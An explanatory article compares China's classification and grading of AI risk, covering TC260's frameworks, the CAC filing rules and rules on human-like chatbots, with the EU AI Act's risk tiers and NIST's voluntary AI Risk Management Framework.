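# China's classification and grading of AI risk compared with EU and US risk tiers

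## What are classification, grading and risk tiers?

Artificial intelligence (AI) ranges from spam filters to software that controls power stations, and governments rarely want the same rules for all of it. China, the European Union and the United States each have a way of sorting AI by the danger it poses. Chinese regulators call theirs *fenlei fenji* (分类分级), "classification and grading", and also apply it to data and companies. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, ties legal duties to an AI system's category. The nearest American counterpart is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary guide published in January 2023.

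Four bodies matter most in this comparison. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is China's main regulator of internet content, data and AI. Companies had registered more than 700 generative models with it by the end of 2025, according to China Briefing, a publication for foreign businesses. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, works under the CAC's guidance and writes technical standards and frameworks, including an AI Safety Governance Framework. SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) provides the first version in English. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, proposed the AI Act, and its AI Office enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, wrote the AI RMF but has no power to make anyone follow it.

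A recent executive order told US federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, as ExecutiveGov reported in *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. In new US government documents, "super intelligence" may therefore just mean AI.

### Sorting by kind and ranking by seriousness

Classifying something means saying what kind of thing it is, and grading it means saying how serious it is. Hospital staff classify patients when they put heart patients on one ward and children on another, but a visitor can't tell from a ward's name whether anyone on it is in danger. A triage nurse grades patients by giving them red, yellow or green tags, and a red tag may go to someone having a heart attack or someone hurt in a road accident. A small clinic with a single ward can triage patients without sorting them by speciality, and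 a hospital with no emergency department can sort them by speciality without triage. Large hospitals do both because they need to know which doctor to call and how quickly.

Chinese regulators usually classify first and then grade, and they did this for data before they drafted anything similar for AI applications. TC260 released a national standard on data classification and grading, GB/T 43697-2024, in March 2024. According to LexBlog, a company that handles data must first classify it by identifying the sector it belongs to, and the authorities for each sector publish the detailed categories. The company then grades the data as core, important or general. In finance, for instance, one set of guidelines separates business management data (settlement, staffing, marketing) from system operations data (configurations, logs), and then ranks financial data in four tiers, according to the law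 firm Linklaters. China's industry ministry, MIIT, applies the same method to companies. Its trial guideline on the cybersecurity of industrial-internet firms, *工业互联网企业网络安全分类分级管理指南（试行）*, divides them into three kinds: manufacturers that connect their plants, the platforms that serve them, and the operators of the identifier system that the network relies on. The ministry says it wants differentiated and finer-grained management, with effort concentrated on what matters most.

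English summaries often blur classification and grading. Linklaters' *China* (2024), a briefing on the data standard, says the standard "classifies" data as core, important or general, although in Chinese terms those are grades. European officials use the verb just as loosely when they call a system "classified as high-risk". Readers comparing Chinese and European rules should therefore check which step "classification" refers to.

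The central Chinese text on AI is a draft that TC260 issued for comment on 15 July 2026. Mok (2026) translates its title as *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications*. According to China Briefing, developers and operators would classify an application by the setting in which people use it (finance, healthcare, education), the task it performs (generating content, supporting decisions, controlling something autonomously), and how capable and autonomous it is. They would then grade it at one of five levels: low, general, relatively serious, major or extraordinarily major. The third criterion fits a little awkwardly in a classification, since capability comes in degrees and more of it will often mean more danger, which makes kind and seriousness harder to separate in practice than in the hospital example.

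This draft also marks a change of emphasis. In February 2023, O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan's *Lessons From the World's Two Experiments in AI Governance* described China as writing separate rules for each type of algorithm, first for recommendation systems and then for "deep synthesis" tools such as those behind deepfakes. Those rules sorted AI by type and did not rank all of it on one scale of seriousness. The EU was meanwhile drafting a single law with ranked categories. A Chinese scale for AI applications in general would narrow that difference, at least on paper.

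Under the EU's AI Act, a system's tier depends mainly on whether its intended purpose appears on a list that legislators drew up in advance, and much less on a measurement of how likely or severe the harm would be. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, treats this as a basic difference from NIST's approach, in which an organisation repeatedly assesses each system in its context. In the Chinese terms, a European company mostly classifies its product, and legislators have already set the grade, whereas an American company using NIST's guide has to do the grading itself.

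### Likelihood and severity

Grading by risk requires a definition of risk. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) defines it as a composite of the probability that an event occurs and the magnitude of its consequences. When both are expressed as real numbers, the simplest composite is their product. Suppose one system has a 1 in 10 chance each year of causing a loss of €10,000, and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a loss of €1 million. Each has an expected loss of €1,000 a year, so they carry equal risk by this measure.

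Such numbers are seldom available for AI. NIST lists the lack of agreed and reliable metrics as one of the main obstacles to measuring AI risk, and adds that being unable to measure a risk doesn't mean the risk is high or low. Assessors therefore tend to use rough scores and a table called a risk matrix. The matrix below, invented for illustration, multiplies a likelihood score by a severity score. A result of 1 or 2 is low, 3 or 4 is medium, and 6 or more is high.

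| | Minor harm (1) | Serious harm (2) | Catastrophic harm (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unlikely (1)** | 1, low | 2, low | 3, medium |
| **Possible (2)** | 2, low | 4, medium | 6, high |
| **Likely (3)** | 3, medium | 6, high | 9, high |

An unlikely catastrophe and a likely nuisance both score 3 here, even though the catastrophe may be a million times worse than a minor harm rather than three times worse. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 only put harms in order. The matrix's designers can correct for this by rating everything in the right-hand column as high, however unlikely. That choice depends on how much weight they give to rare disasters, so two governments could use the same matrix and choose differently.

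Chinese researchers have applied the technique to language models. In *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first classified risks by whether they arise inside the model or in its use. With AI and human experts working together, they then broke real safety cases down onto standardised "risk label cards". They scored them with an adapted version of DREAD, a scheme software engineers use to rank security threats, and mapped the risks at high, medium and low levels. The team also criticised existing schemes for classifying and grading language-model risks as fragmented, so the method is hardly settled within China either.

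TC260's draft for AI applications uses the same two factors, probability and severity. When an application has several results, the highest and strictest applicable standard decides the overall level. This seems to mean that a tutoring app with a low risk to computer systems, a low risk of physical injury and a relatively serious risk to how children think would be graded relatively serious overall, whereas averaging the three would obscure the serious risk.

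Some grading schemes do not use likelihood. Under the Chinese data standard, companies grade data by how severe the harm would be if someone leaked, altered, destroyed or misused the data, and by who would be harmed. The grade does not depend on how likely such an event is.

### Whose harm counts

Two people can apply the same matrix correctly and still reach different grades. Suppose they are assessing a chatbot that summarises the news for several million readers. The first assessor counts only bodily injury and financial loss and judges serious harm of that sort unlikely, which gives a score of 2 and a low grade. The second also counts the damage that false stories do to public debate and judges serious harm of that sort likely, which gives a score of 6 and a high grade. They could agree on every fact about the chatbot and still grade it differently, because they disagree about which harms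 belong in the severity column.

The Chinese data standard answers this question explicitly. The next table rearranges the standard's grading rules as KPMG (2024) reproduced them. General data has four levels of its own, from 1 (lowest) to 4 (highest).

| Who or what suffers | Ordinary harm | Serious harm | Especially serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Individuals or organisations** | General data, level 2 | General data, level 3 | General data, level 4 |
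| **The economy, social order or the public interest** | General data, level 4 | Important data | Core data |
| **National security** | Important data | Core data | Core data |

Serious harm thus leads to three different grades, depending on the row. Especially serious harm to a person's rights gets the same grade as ordinary harm to social order, and harm to individuals alone never moves data out of the general class. The grades therefore depend on a ranking of interests as well as on severity, and a European or American assessor who used the severity scale without that ranking would often reach a different grade.

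The list of harms differs between countries for AI too, and governments can change it. An appendix to TC260's draft covers risks in five domains: cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition and derivative risks, and ethics. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), as NIST notes in the framework's online edition. The revision is still in progress, and since the framework is voluntary, an American company may still count misinformation as a harm. But the official lists are diverging on the kind of harm that divided the two assessors of the news chatbot, and no change to the matrix would reconcile the lists.

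### Tiers that bind and tiers that advise

A risk tier is a level in a ranking of risk that comes with particular duties or advice. Software that sorts job applicants' CVs, for example, is high-risk under the EU's AI Act, and this tier brings duties. According to the European Commission, from 2 December 2027 the company selling the software must have a system for assessing and reducing risks, good-quality data, activity logs, detailed documentation and human oversight, among other things, before the product reaches the market. National authorities supervise the market. A company can't opt out of the tier merely because it thinks its product is harmless, though the Act contains exceptions.

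An American employer who uses NIST's guide might also rate such software as high-risk. The guide then recommends giving it the most urgent attention and the most thorough risk management. NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk is tolerable, within existing laws and sector rules. A second employer could rate the same software lower without breaking any NIST rule, because the framework is "intended for voluntary use", according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

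The same label can carry different consequences in the EU and the US. In the EU, "unacceptable risk" is the heading for nine practices, including social scoring, that the AI Act prohibits by law (the ninth from December 2026). NIST also describes some levels of risk as "unacceptable", for example when catastrophic risks are present, and advises organisations to stop development and deployment safely until they can manage the risk. This advice could apply to any AI system, but following it is voluntary.

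Some standards fall between binding law and mere advice. Chinese GB/T national standards are recommendations, so a finished version of TC260's AI standard would probably not bind anyone directly. But China Briefing notes that regulators frequently use such standards to judge compliance with binding laws, and it expects state-owned enterprises to write this one into their tenders. NIST's framework has gained some of the same influence. Dhiman notes that US agencies increasingly treat it as an expected baseline in procurement, and that Colorado's original AI law offered companies a legal defence if they followed it, until the state replaced that law in 2026. A tier's practical force therefore depends on how regulators, courts and large customers use it, as well as on its formal status.

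Officials explain the EU AI Act's tiers with a pyramid, which has a small band of prohibited uses at the top and a broad base of uses that face no new rules. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Pyramid of risks* (2021), which covered the first draft, called the second band from the bottom "limited risk"; the Commission's current page calls it "transparency risk". Gil Gasiola argues in *Rebuilding the pyramid* (2025) that the picture oversimplifies and distorts the law, which expressly defines only the high-risk level. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, makes clear in *Risk levels* that the four levels apply only to AI systems. General-purpose models, on which developers build many different products, come under separate requirements. The most capable models are general-purpose ones, so the pyramid is a poor guide to how the EU deals with the gravest dangers.

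Under NIST's guide, each organisation ranks its own risks. The guide has no list of high-risk uses and no set number of levels.

Officials in Beijing, Brussels and Washington thus use similar words, such as risk, severity, level, high and unacceptable, but they may not agree on what those words mean. Agreement matters most for the risks that could kill large numbers of people or put an AI system beyond human control. Chinese and American officials might both call such a risk grave, yet mean different things by it or have no obligation to act.

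## How do China's binding rules decide which AI services face stricter duties?

China has no general AI statute. The CAC and other agencies regulate AI mostly through departmental rules, each covering one type of service. *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China* places these rules on the third of four tiers in Chinese law, below the statutes of the national legislature and the regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet. Their low rank probably explains why their fines are small and why they often rely on higher laws for punishment.

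The rules on recommendation algorithms, generative AI and human-like chatbots all provide for "classified and graded" supervision, but none contains a scale of levels like the one in TC260's draft standard. Instead, stricter duties apply when a service meets certain conditions, the most important of which is the power to influence public opinion.

### From networks to algorithms

Chinese regulators ranked computer networks before they ranked AI. Under the country's cybersecurity protection scheme, operators place each system at one of five levels, depending on whom a breakdown would hurt and how badly, and higher levels carry heavier security duties. The Data Security Law of 2021 took a similar approach to data, giving core data the strictest protection. TC260 has since used five levels for AI too, in version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework and in the draft standard for AI applications.

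The State Council's departments brought the method to algorithms in March 2022, when their rules on algorithmic recommendation took effect. "Recommendation" is a broad term here. It includes software that generates content, personalises a feed, ranks or filters search results, or dispatches work to delivery riders. Under Article 23, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2022), the CAC and other departments must set up a "graded and categorized" system for managing providers. They are to take account of:

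- a service's "public opinion properties" or its "social mobilization capability";
- the categories of content it carries;
- the number of its users;
- the importance of the data it handles;
- how far it interferes in what users do.

The list in Article 23 mixes categories, such as types of content, with quantities, such as user numbers. Its reference to the importance of data presumably brings in the grades from the data rules. But Article 23 sets no weights, cut-offs or number of levels, so nobody can work out a service's grade from it. For example, it doesn't settle whether an app that shows cookery videos to 50 million people should rank above or below one that hosts arguments about local government among 50,000.

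The CAC, MIIT and five other bodies used the same formula in the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. Article 3 provides for supervision that is "inclusive and prudent" as well as classified and graded. Article 16 leaves the grading itself to the responsible departments, which are to write classification and grading rules or guidelines that suit the technology and its uses in each sector. Three years later, TC260's draft is the closest thing to a general scale. According to China Briefing, TC260 also called in July 2026 for participants to draft security documents on AI applications in finance, healthcare and broadcasting, so more detailed guidance for these sectors may follow.

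### The public-opinion test

While the scale remains unfinished, the binding rules mainly use one test, which is whether a service has public opinion properties or can mobilise society. Under the 2022 rules, a provider whose service meets this test must file its algorithm with the CAC and carry out a security assessment. Article 17 of the generative AI measures imposes the same two duties on generative services that meet the test. The rules on deep synthesis (deepfakes and similar tools) extend the filing duty to the companies that supply the services' technology, according to the law firm Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026).

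In plain words, regulators ask whether a service could shape what many people think or get many people to act together, and either is enough. Neither the 2022 rules nor the 2023 measures define the legal phrase for this test, although the 2023 measures define generative AI technology, its providers and its users. Both texts refer companies to other state regulations for the security assessment. A public chatbot that answers questions on any subject seems clearly covered. An app that touches up holiday photographs is harder to classify, and a cautious company might well file anyway.

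Under these provisions, any service that meets the test has to file and undergo assessment. Other services have neither duty, however many of the other criteria in Article 23 they satisfy.

The public-opinion test decides which services face extra supervision, but services that don't meet it still have duties. Every recommendation provider must explain the basic workings of its algorithm and let users switch off personalisation. It must not lead minors into online addiction or use shoppers' habits to charge them unreasonably different prices. Platforms that dispatch workers must protect those workers' pay and rest.

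### Filing an algorithm

Chinese regulators call the procedure *bei'an* (备案), usually translated as "filing" or "registration". The 2022 rules set out the following steps, which the generative AI measures also adopt:

1. Within ten working days of starting the service, the provider submits its name, the form of the service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the information it plans to publish. It does this through an online filing system.
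2. The national or provincial internet authority has 30 working days to respond. If the documents are complete, it issues a filing number and publishes the entry. If they are incomplete, it refuses and explains why.
3. The provider displays the number prominently on its website or app, with a link to the published information.
4. The provider reports any change in the filed information within ten working days, and cancels the filing within 20 working days of closing the service.

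This is formally a notification rather than a licence, because the service may already be running and the authority only has to check that the documents are complete. The difference may be smaller in practice. Wang and colleagues describe providers as registering before they offer their services, and the CAC and other departments can also assess an algorithm's security themselves and set a deadline for corrections.

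For the security assessment of generative services, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025 specifies requirements for training data, model security and protective measures, according to *AI laws and regulation in China*, a guide by the law firm CMS. Like other recommended standards, the standard has informal force. During inspections, regulators may also ask a provider to explain the source, size and labelling of its training data and how its algorithm works.

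The registers have grown quickly. Wang and colleagues cite a count of 2,579 entries in August 2024: 1,919 deep synthesis algorithms, 446 information-service algorithms, 188 generative AI services and 26 local entries. China Briefing now puts total algorithm filings above 6,000 and reports that 48 generative services joined in March 2026 alone. The two totals may not cover the same registers, but the number has probably more than doubled in two years. Because thousands of services cross the threshold, it works more like an entry requirement for offering AI to the Chinese public than a way to identify a few dangerous services.

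Intermediaries reportedly charge 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000) to prepare one generative AI filing. The highest fine under the 2022 rules, for example for filing with false documents, is 100,000 yuan, so an expensive intermediary can cost nearly as much as the maximum fine. A bigger threat to a large company is that the authorities can cancel its filing and order it to suspend updates.

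### Chatbots that imitate people

Since 15 July 2026, China has also regulated AI services based on whether they imitate a person's character, way of thinking and manner of speaking to keep up an emotional relationship with the user. The CAC, MIIT and three other agencies published these rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services, in April, and Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) confirmed their start. Customer-service bots, work assistants and study tools are exempt unless they involve continuing emotional interaction. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) names users' emotional dependence among the risks that prompted the measures.

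When a provider launches a human-like service or adds human-like functions, it must assess the service's safety and send a report to the provincial internet authority. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the provider must also do this when new technology significantly changes the service, when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, or when risks may affect national security or the public interest.

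Launching a companion app is enough to require an assessment, even if the app has only 300 users and could not sway public opinion. The user thresholds seem to serve mainly to prompt another assessment once an app has grown. Here the duty depends on the kind of service, and size affects only how often an assessment is needed.

The assessment also differs in content. The provider must examine how well it recognises users in extreme distress and intervenes, how long people use the service, how old they are, and how it protects minors and older people. It must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. App stores must check a service's assessment and filing status and act against apps that break the rules, for instance by refusing to list them.

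Regulators changed several of these protections between the CAC's draft of December 2025 and the final text.

| | Draft, December 2025 | Final measures, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Minors** | Emotional companionship allowed with a guardian's consent | No virtual relatives or partners for any minor; a guardian's consent for other human-like services under age 14 |
| **Older users** | No imitation of their relatives or other people close to them | Guidance and prominent risk warnings; no such ban |
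| **A user who threatens suicide** | A human takes over the conversation and the provider contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The provider intervenes with suitable help and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
| **Risks that trigger an assessment** | Risks to national security, the public interest or the rights of individuals and organisations, or missing safeguards | Risks to national security, the public interest "and the like" |
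| **Fines** | None of its own | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan; 100,000 to 200,000 yuan where a breach endangers life or health and causes harm |

The changes strengthened some protections and weakened others. An outright ban now protects minors, and harm to life or health now carries the highest fine. But older users lost a specific protection, and a risk to individual rights is no longer listed as enough on its own to trigger an assessment.

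The legal scholars Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, also object that the measures use a single criterion to identify vulnerable people. They propose adding a person's mental state as a criterion and evaluating risk early. Their objection has some merit because the special protections depend on age. A lonely 30-year-old with severe depression counts as an ordinary adult until the provider notices signs of dependence or crisis.

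### Expert review for risky research

In spring 2026 ten departments also issued trial measures on AI ethics review, which apply before AI reaches the public. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 et al., 2026) describes the measures as turning abstract ethical principles into procedural requirements that others can check. Organisations whose work may pose ethical risks must set up an ethics committee and review the work. Latham & Watkins add that certain high-risk activities affecting people's behaviour, emotions or health must also go through expert review.

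CMS picks out three kinds of development work from the trial ethics measures, whose title it translates slightly differently:

- systems that combine humans and AI and strongly influence people's behaviour, psychological and emotional states, life or health;
- algorithms, applications and systems that can mobilise the public or guide social consciousness;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems that developers intend for settings with safety risks or threats to personal health.

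These are probably the activities that need expert review, although CMS doesn't label them that way. Public influence appears again, but the other two entries in the list concern people's minds and bodies.

### Two draft laws and no statute

A comprehensive law could have replaced these separate rules with one set of grades. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institute, published a Model AI Law in August 2023 and version 2.0 in April 2024. The model law would create a "negative list" of AI. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, anyone working with AI on the list would need permission in advance, while everyone else would only have to register. Developers and providers of listed AI would also have to keep technical documents, run a quality management system and ensure human oversight. Separate duties would apply to foundation models,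 the general models on which others build products, because their faults can spread to all of those products.

A different group of scholars released a competing draft in March 2024. It would single out "critical AI", meaning applications that significantly affect infrastructure, individual rights or the interests of society. Healthcare, self-driving cars and other special fields would have their own rules. According to Wang and colleagues, developers would need no permission to start, and the stricter duties would begin only once the authorities had designated a company's AI as critical. Developers would ordinarily be liable for damage only if they were at fault, but if critical AI caused the damage, the court would presume fault unless the developer proved otherwise.

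The drafts differ mainly in timing. A negative list lets officials stop a dangerous system before anyone uses it, but it delays harmless projects in the listed categories. Designation avoids that delay but depends on officials noticing a critical system early enough, which would be a serious weakness if the system could do irreversible damage on its first day.

Lawmakers have adopted neither draft. The State Council's work plans for 2023 and 2024 listed an AI law, but China Briefing reports that a comprehensive law then dropped out of the 2025 legislative agenda in favour of pilots, standards and targeted rules. CMS, however, reports that the 2024 and 2025 agendas of the legislature's standing committee still included projects on the "healthy development" of AI. Both could be right if the government gave up on a single AI law for now but kept a vaguer item on the agenda. CMS knew of no official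 draft by December 2025.

### Political influence or harm to individuals?

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) argue that China classifies AI risk mainly by a system's capacity to shape political discourse, and much less by its potential to harm individual rights. They think this reflects a different moral foundation from Europe's. They make the claim in one sentence of a paper about statistical tests for AI, and they offer no data on how Chinese officials apply the rules. The claim still matters because, if it is right, a Chinese "high" grade and a European one measure different things.

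The public-opinion test is the best evidence for this claim. A bank's internal loan-scoring model can do real harm to the people it turns down, but it would normally fall outside the test because it publishes nothing. A chatbot that talks to millions about current affairs would meet the test even if it had never hurt anyone. The content rules in the generative AI measures also give prominence to politics, beginning their list of duties with socialist core values and a ban on inciting subversion. Some late changes to the rules fit the claim too. DigiChina records that regulators removed wording that barred "discriminatory or biased user tags" when they finished the 2022 rules. Regulators later removed individual rights from the assessment trigger for human-like services. The data standard's low ranking of harm to individuals is also consistent with the claim.

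There is a good deal of evidence on the other side. The 2022 rules gained protections for older people in the same revision, and the 2023 measures require providers to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, sex, age, occupation and health, among other grounds. The fines in the 2022 rules don't follow a political pattern either. A provider can be fined under the rules themselves for hiding from users how its algorithm works or giving them no way to switch it off, but the rules leave any penalty for failing to promote "mainstream value orientations" to other laws. Fines for mishandling personal information are far larger, at up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or five percent of the previous year's turnover, according to China Briefing.

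Much of the regulation of physical danger also happens outside the CAC's AI rules. China has had a national standard for levels of driving automation since 2021, and in November 2023 MIIT and the police, housing and transport ministries opened a pilot for cars that drive themselves under certain conditions. Looking only at the CAC's registers would therefore give the false impression that Chinese officials worry about little except speech. Even the public-opinion test partly measures reach, and a service that reaches millions can spread fraud or dangerous medical advice as easily as political dissent.

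The only Chinese rules Levy and Perl cite are the filing rules introduced in 2022 and 2023. Their claim fits those rules but is too strong for China's rules as a whole in 2026. The measures on human-like services set a company's duties according to emotional dependence, age and danger to life, and the ethics measures single out risks to health alongside public mobilisation. Political influence remains the most common reason for extra supervision, but individual harm now triggers some of it directly.

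None of these triggers depends on how capable a model is. The generative AI measures also exempt companies and research institutes that develop the technology without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory could therefore train a model able to help people build weapons, keep it in-house, and have no duty under those measures to file it or assess its security. The ethics measures might apply to such a laboratory, since they cover research and development. But of the activities CMS names, only highly autonomous decision-making is closely related to loss of control, and only where the developer intends to use the system in a dangerous setting.

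## How do China's Global AI Governance Initiative and AI Safety Governance Framework grade risk?

China's binding rules call for graded supervision but contain no general scale for it. TC260 has been working on one in non-binding documents. The idea appeared in October 2023 in the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese policy statement for an international audience. TC260 then developed it in its AI Safety Governance Framework, released in a new version each September (Framework 1.0 in 2024, 2.0 in 2025 and 3.0 in 2026), and in the draft grading standard of July 2026.

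### A short passage in the Initiative

The CAC published the Initiative on 18 October 2023. *迈向敏捷治理，构建基础教育人工智能应用分类分级治理体系* (Guo and Feng, 2026), an article about AI in schools, quotes the Chinese text of the Initiative's passage on grading. The passage calls for agile governance, a quick and effective response, a system to test and assess risk levels, and "classified and graded management" (分类分级管理), which often appears in English versions of Chinese documents as "tiered and category-based management".

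The passage does not specify how many levels there should be, what would put a system in each one, who would do the testing or what would follow from a high result. A government could accept it and use two levels or ten, and could ban everything at the top level or merely advise caution. This lack of detail probably makes the text easier for other governments to support, but their support would not mean they agreed on how to treat any particular system.

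China followed the Initiative with a Global AI Governance Action Plan in 2025. Yao, Jiang and colleagues at Fudan University used the plan as the starting point for their review of global governance trends, *全球人工智能治理趋势* (2026). But the detailed work on risk levels is in TC260's technical documents.

### Framework 1.0 sorts risks by type

TC260 released Framework 1.0 on 9 September 2024 to implement the Initiative, according to the introduction in SESEC's English edition. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes this version as a governance "toolbox", not a new hard law. The framework describes AI risks and sets out principles, countermeasures and guidelines. AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, records that the framework applies mainly to the private sector.

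TC260 divided the risks into inherent risks and application risks. Inherent risks, such as a model making up facts, come from the technology itself. SESEC lists three types of inherent risk, which come from models and algorithms, data, and systems. Application risks, such as a fraudster cloning someone's voice, come from how people use the technology, and TC260 divided them into four types.

These headings don't indicate how serious a risk is. The same flaw could make a chatbot give the wrong opening hours for a museum or the wrong dose of a drug, and both mistakes would belong under the same heading. TC260 knew that grading was missing, and the framework proposed that AI systems be graded. On the day of release, MLex's *Update to China's AI framework* (2024) reported this proposal as a tiered and category-based management system for AI applications, but the levels came a year later.

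Framework 1.0 also proposed registering AI systems in particular industries and those whose computing and reasoning capacities reached a certain threshold, though it gave no figure for the threshold. By contrast, none of the triggers in China's binding rules on AI services depends on how capable a model is.

Framework 1.0 was not binding when it was released in September 2024, but it led to a binding requirement in about a year. In January 2025, TC260 published a draft "standards system", a plan that matched the framework's risk types with existing and future technical standards. Some of the planned standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by October 2025, and one of them is mandatory.

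### Framework 2.0 adds the five levels

Framework 2.0, from 15 September 2025, added a third family of risks, called derivative risks, which covers the wider effects of many people using AI. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* gives job losses, pressure on energy and resources, and threats to education and innovation as examples. A coding assistant could pose risks in all three families. It might write faulty code (inherent), help a criminal write malware (application) and leave fewer jobs for junior programmers (derivative).

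TC260 also introduced three criteria for grading risk:

- the application scenario, meaning where and for what purpose people use the AI;
- the level of intelligence, meaning roughly how capable and independent it is;
- the scale of the application.

A system can rate high on one criterion and low on another. A highly autonomous system that controls one chemical plant rates high on setting and level of intelligence but low on scale, while a simple chatbot with 100 million users rates high only on scale. As with the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, the assessor has to decide how much each criterion counts.

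The result is one of five levels. English sources translate the level names so differently that the translations can look like separate scales. The Chinese names in the next table come from a draft practice guide that TC260 published in January 2026.

| Chinese name | SESEC, on Framework 2.0 | China Briefing, on the draft standard |
|---|---|---|
| 低 | Low | Low |
| 一般 | Moderate | General |
| 较大 | Considerable | Relatively serious |
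| 重大 | Major | Major |
| 特别重大 | Extremely serious | Extraordinarily major |

SESEC explains that grading should help target safety measures, but its summary mentions no duties for any particular level. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, calls the scheme "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic" and adds that TC260 wants each sector's regulators to adopt and adapt it. A bank regulator and a health regulator could therefore attach different duties to the same five levels.

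### Framework 3.0 puts more weight on grading

TC260 released the current version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), on 14 September 2026. Its main principles now include grading risks by scenario, level of intelligence, scale and similar dimensions, and then matching measures to the grade (principle 1.2). An appendix sets out grading principles. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report from China's state radio, says the new version puts more emphasis than its predecessors on grading and on measures that fit the level of risk. A commentary in the South Korean outlet OhmyNews (2026) says that the five levels remain, and also mentions detailed rules for individual industries.

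The classification has changed more than the grading. AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, and "embodied" AI, such as robots, now each have their own heading among the application risks. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained the change in a state television interview, 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). He said that what an agent does online can now affect the physical world, whereas earlier digital systems mostly recorded what had already happened there.

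Some of the risk headings are partly political. TC260 counts foreign export controls that cut off chips, software and services as an inherent safety risk, alongside software bugs and contaminated training data. A Chinese hospital and an American one running identical software could therefore have different lists of risks, because only the Chinese hospital would face American export controls.

Wen acknowledged that the framework isn't mandatory but called it a ruler that regulators can measure companies against. He also thinks companies have a commercial reason to follow it, because users may trust them more. Parts of the framework may become binding. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý* reports that officials at the state planning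 commission are also speeding up AI legislation and working on safety standards for the whole life of an AI system.

### The draft standard, step by step

TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal grading standard ten days after it released Framework 2.0. The draft appeared on 15 July 2026, and on China Briefing's account an assessor would work roughly as follows:

1. Describe the application by its setting, its task and its capabilities, and use this description to identify the types of risk it may create.
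2. Check these against the appendix, which lists detailed risks in the five domains, from cyber systems to ethics.
3. Judge how probable each risk is and how severe the effects would be.
4. Combine the two judgements into one of the five levels.
5. Give the whole application the highest level that any of its risks has reached.
6. Repeat the assessment when the application or its use changes.

The fifth step is the easiest to express as a formula. If the five domains receive the levels *g*₁ to *g*₅, numbered from 1 (low) to 5 (extraordinarily major), the overall grade is

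*G* = max(*g*₁, *g*₂, *g*₃, *g*₄, *g*₅).

Under this rule, a longer list of harms can raise an application's grade but never lower it.

Framework 2.0 uses scenario and level of intelligence as criteria for grading, whereas the draft uses them to help classify the application and then grades it by probability and severity. The scale of the application isn't among the draft's three headings for classification. It may still count at the third step, since a fault that reaches more people will usually do more harm. If it doesn't, an experiment in one clinic and a service in every clinic in the country could get the same grade.

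Two trackers, China Briefing and Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method for Cybersecurity Technology*, give 13 September 2027 as the deadline for comments. The year is probably a mistake, because it would make the consultation almost 14 months long, while 13 September 2026 is exactly 60 days after the draft came out. Even 60 days would be more than twice as long as TC260 allowed for comments on its standards system in 2025, which was less than four weeks. If 2026 is correct, the consultation is over and TC260 may already be revising the text.

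### What a grade would require

TC260's *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), the draft practice guide from January, attaches the most concrete consequence to a grade. It gives general safety advice for AI applications in every sector, and TC260 followed it in May with a companion guide on ethics. The drafters came from state research centres, a health ministry data centre, two large banks and technology companies including Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and Xiaomi.

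Under the guide, an organisation planning to use AI first asks whether it needs the application. It then identifies the risks using Framework 2.0 and grades the application on the five-level scale. After that, it assesses the "safety capability maturity" of every organisation that will build, install, run or manage the application. Maturity means how good an organisation is at handling AI safely. TC260 wants each organisation's maturity level to be at least as high as the application's grade. An organisation that falls short should improve or be replaced by a more capable one.

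Unusually for a risk tier, the grade determines how competent the organisations must be. Safety measures are chosen afterwards, based on the setting, the specific risks and the organisations' maturity. A small company with a low maturity level could run a low-risk application but would have to raise that level before taking on a major-risk one.

In the guide, an application's grade determines how capable everyone involved needs to be. Much of the other advice, including which tests the developer should run, depends on the application's classification, or what kind of application it is. If the AI generates content, the developer should test whether it produces illegal or false material. If it controls a machine, the tests should cover collisions and violent shaking. If it affects major decisions, the developer should check whether people can understand its reasoning and whether its answers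 stay stable when someone interferes with the input.

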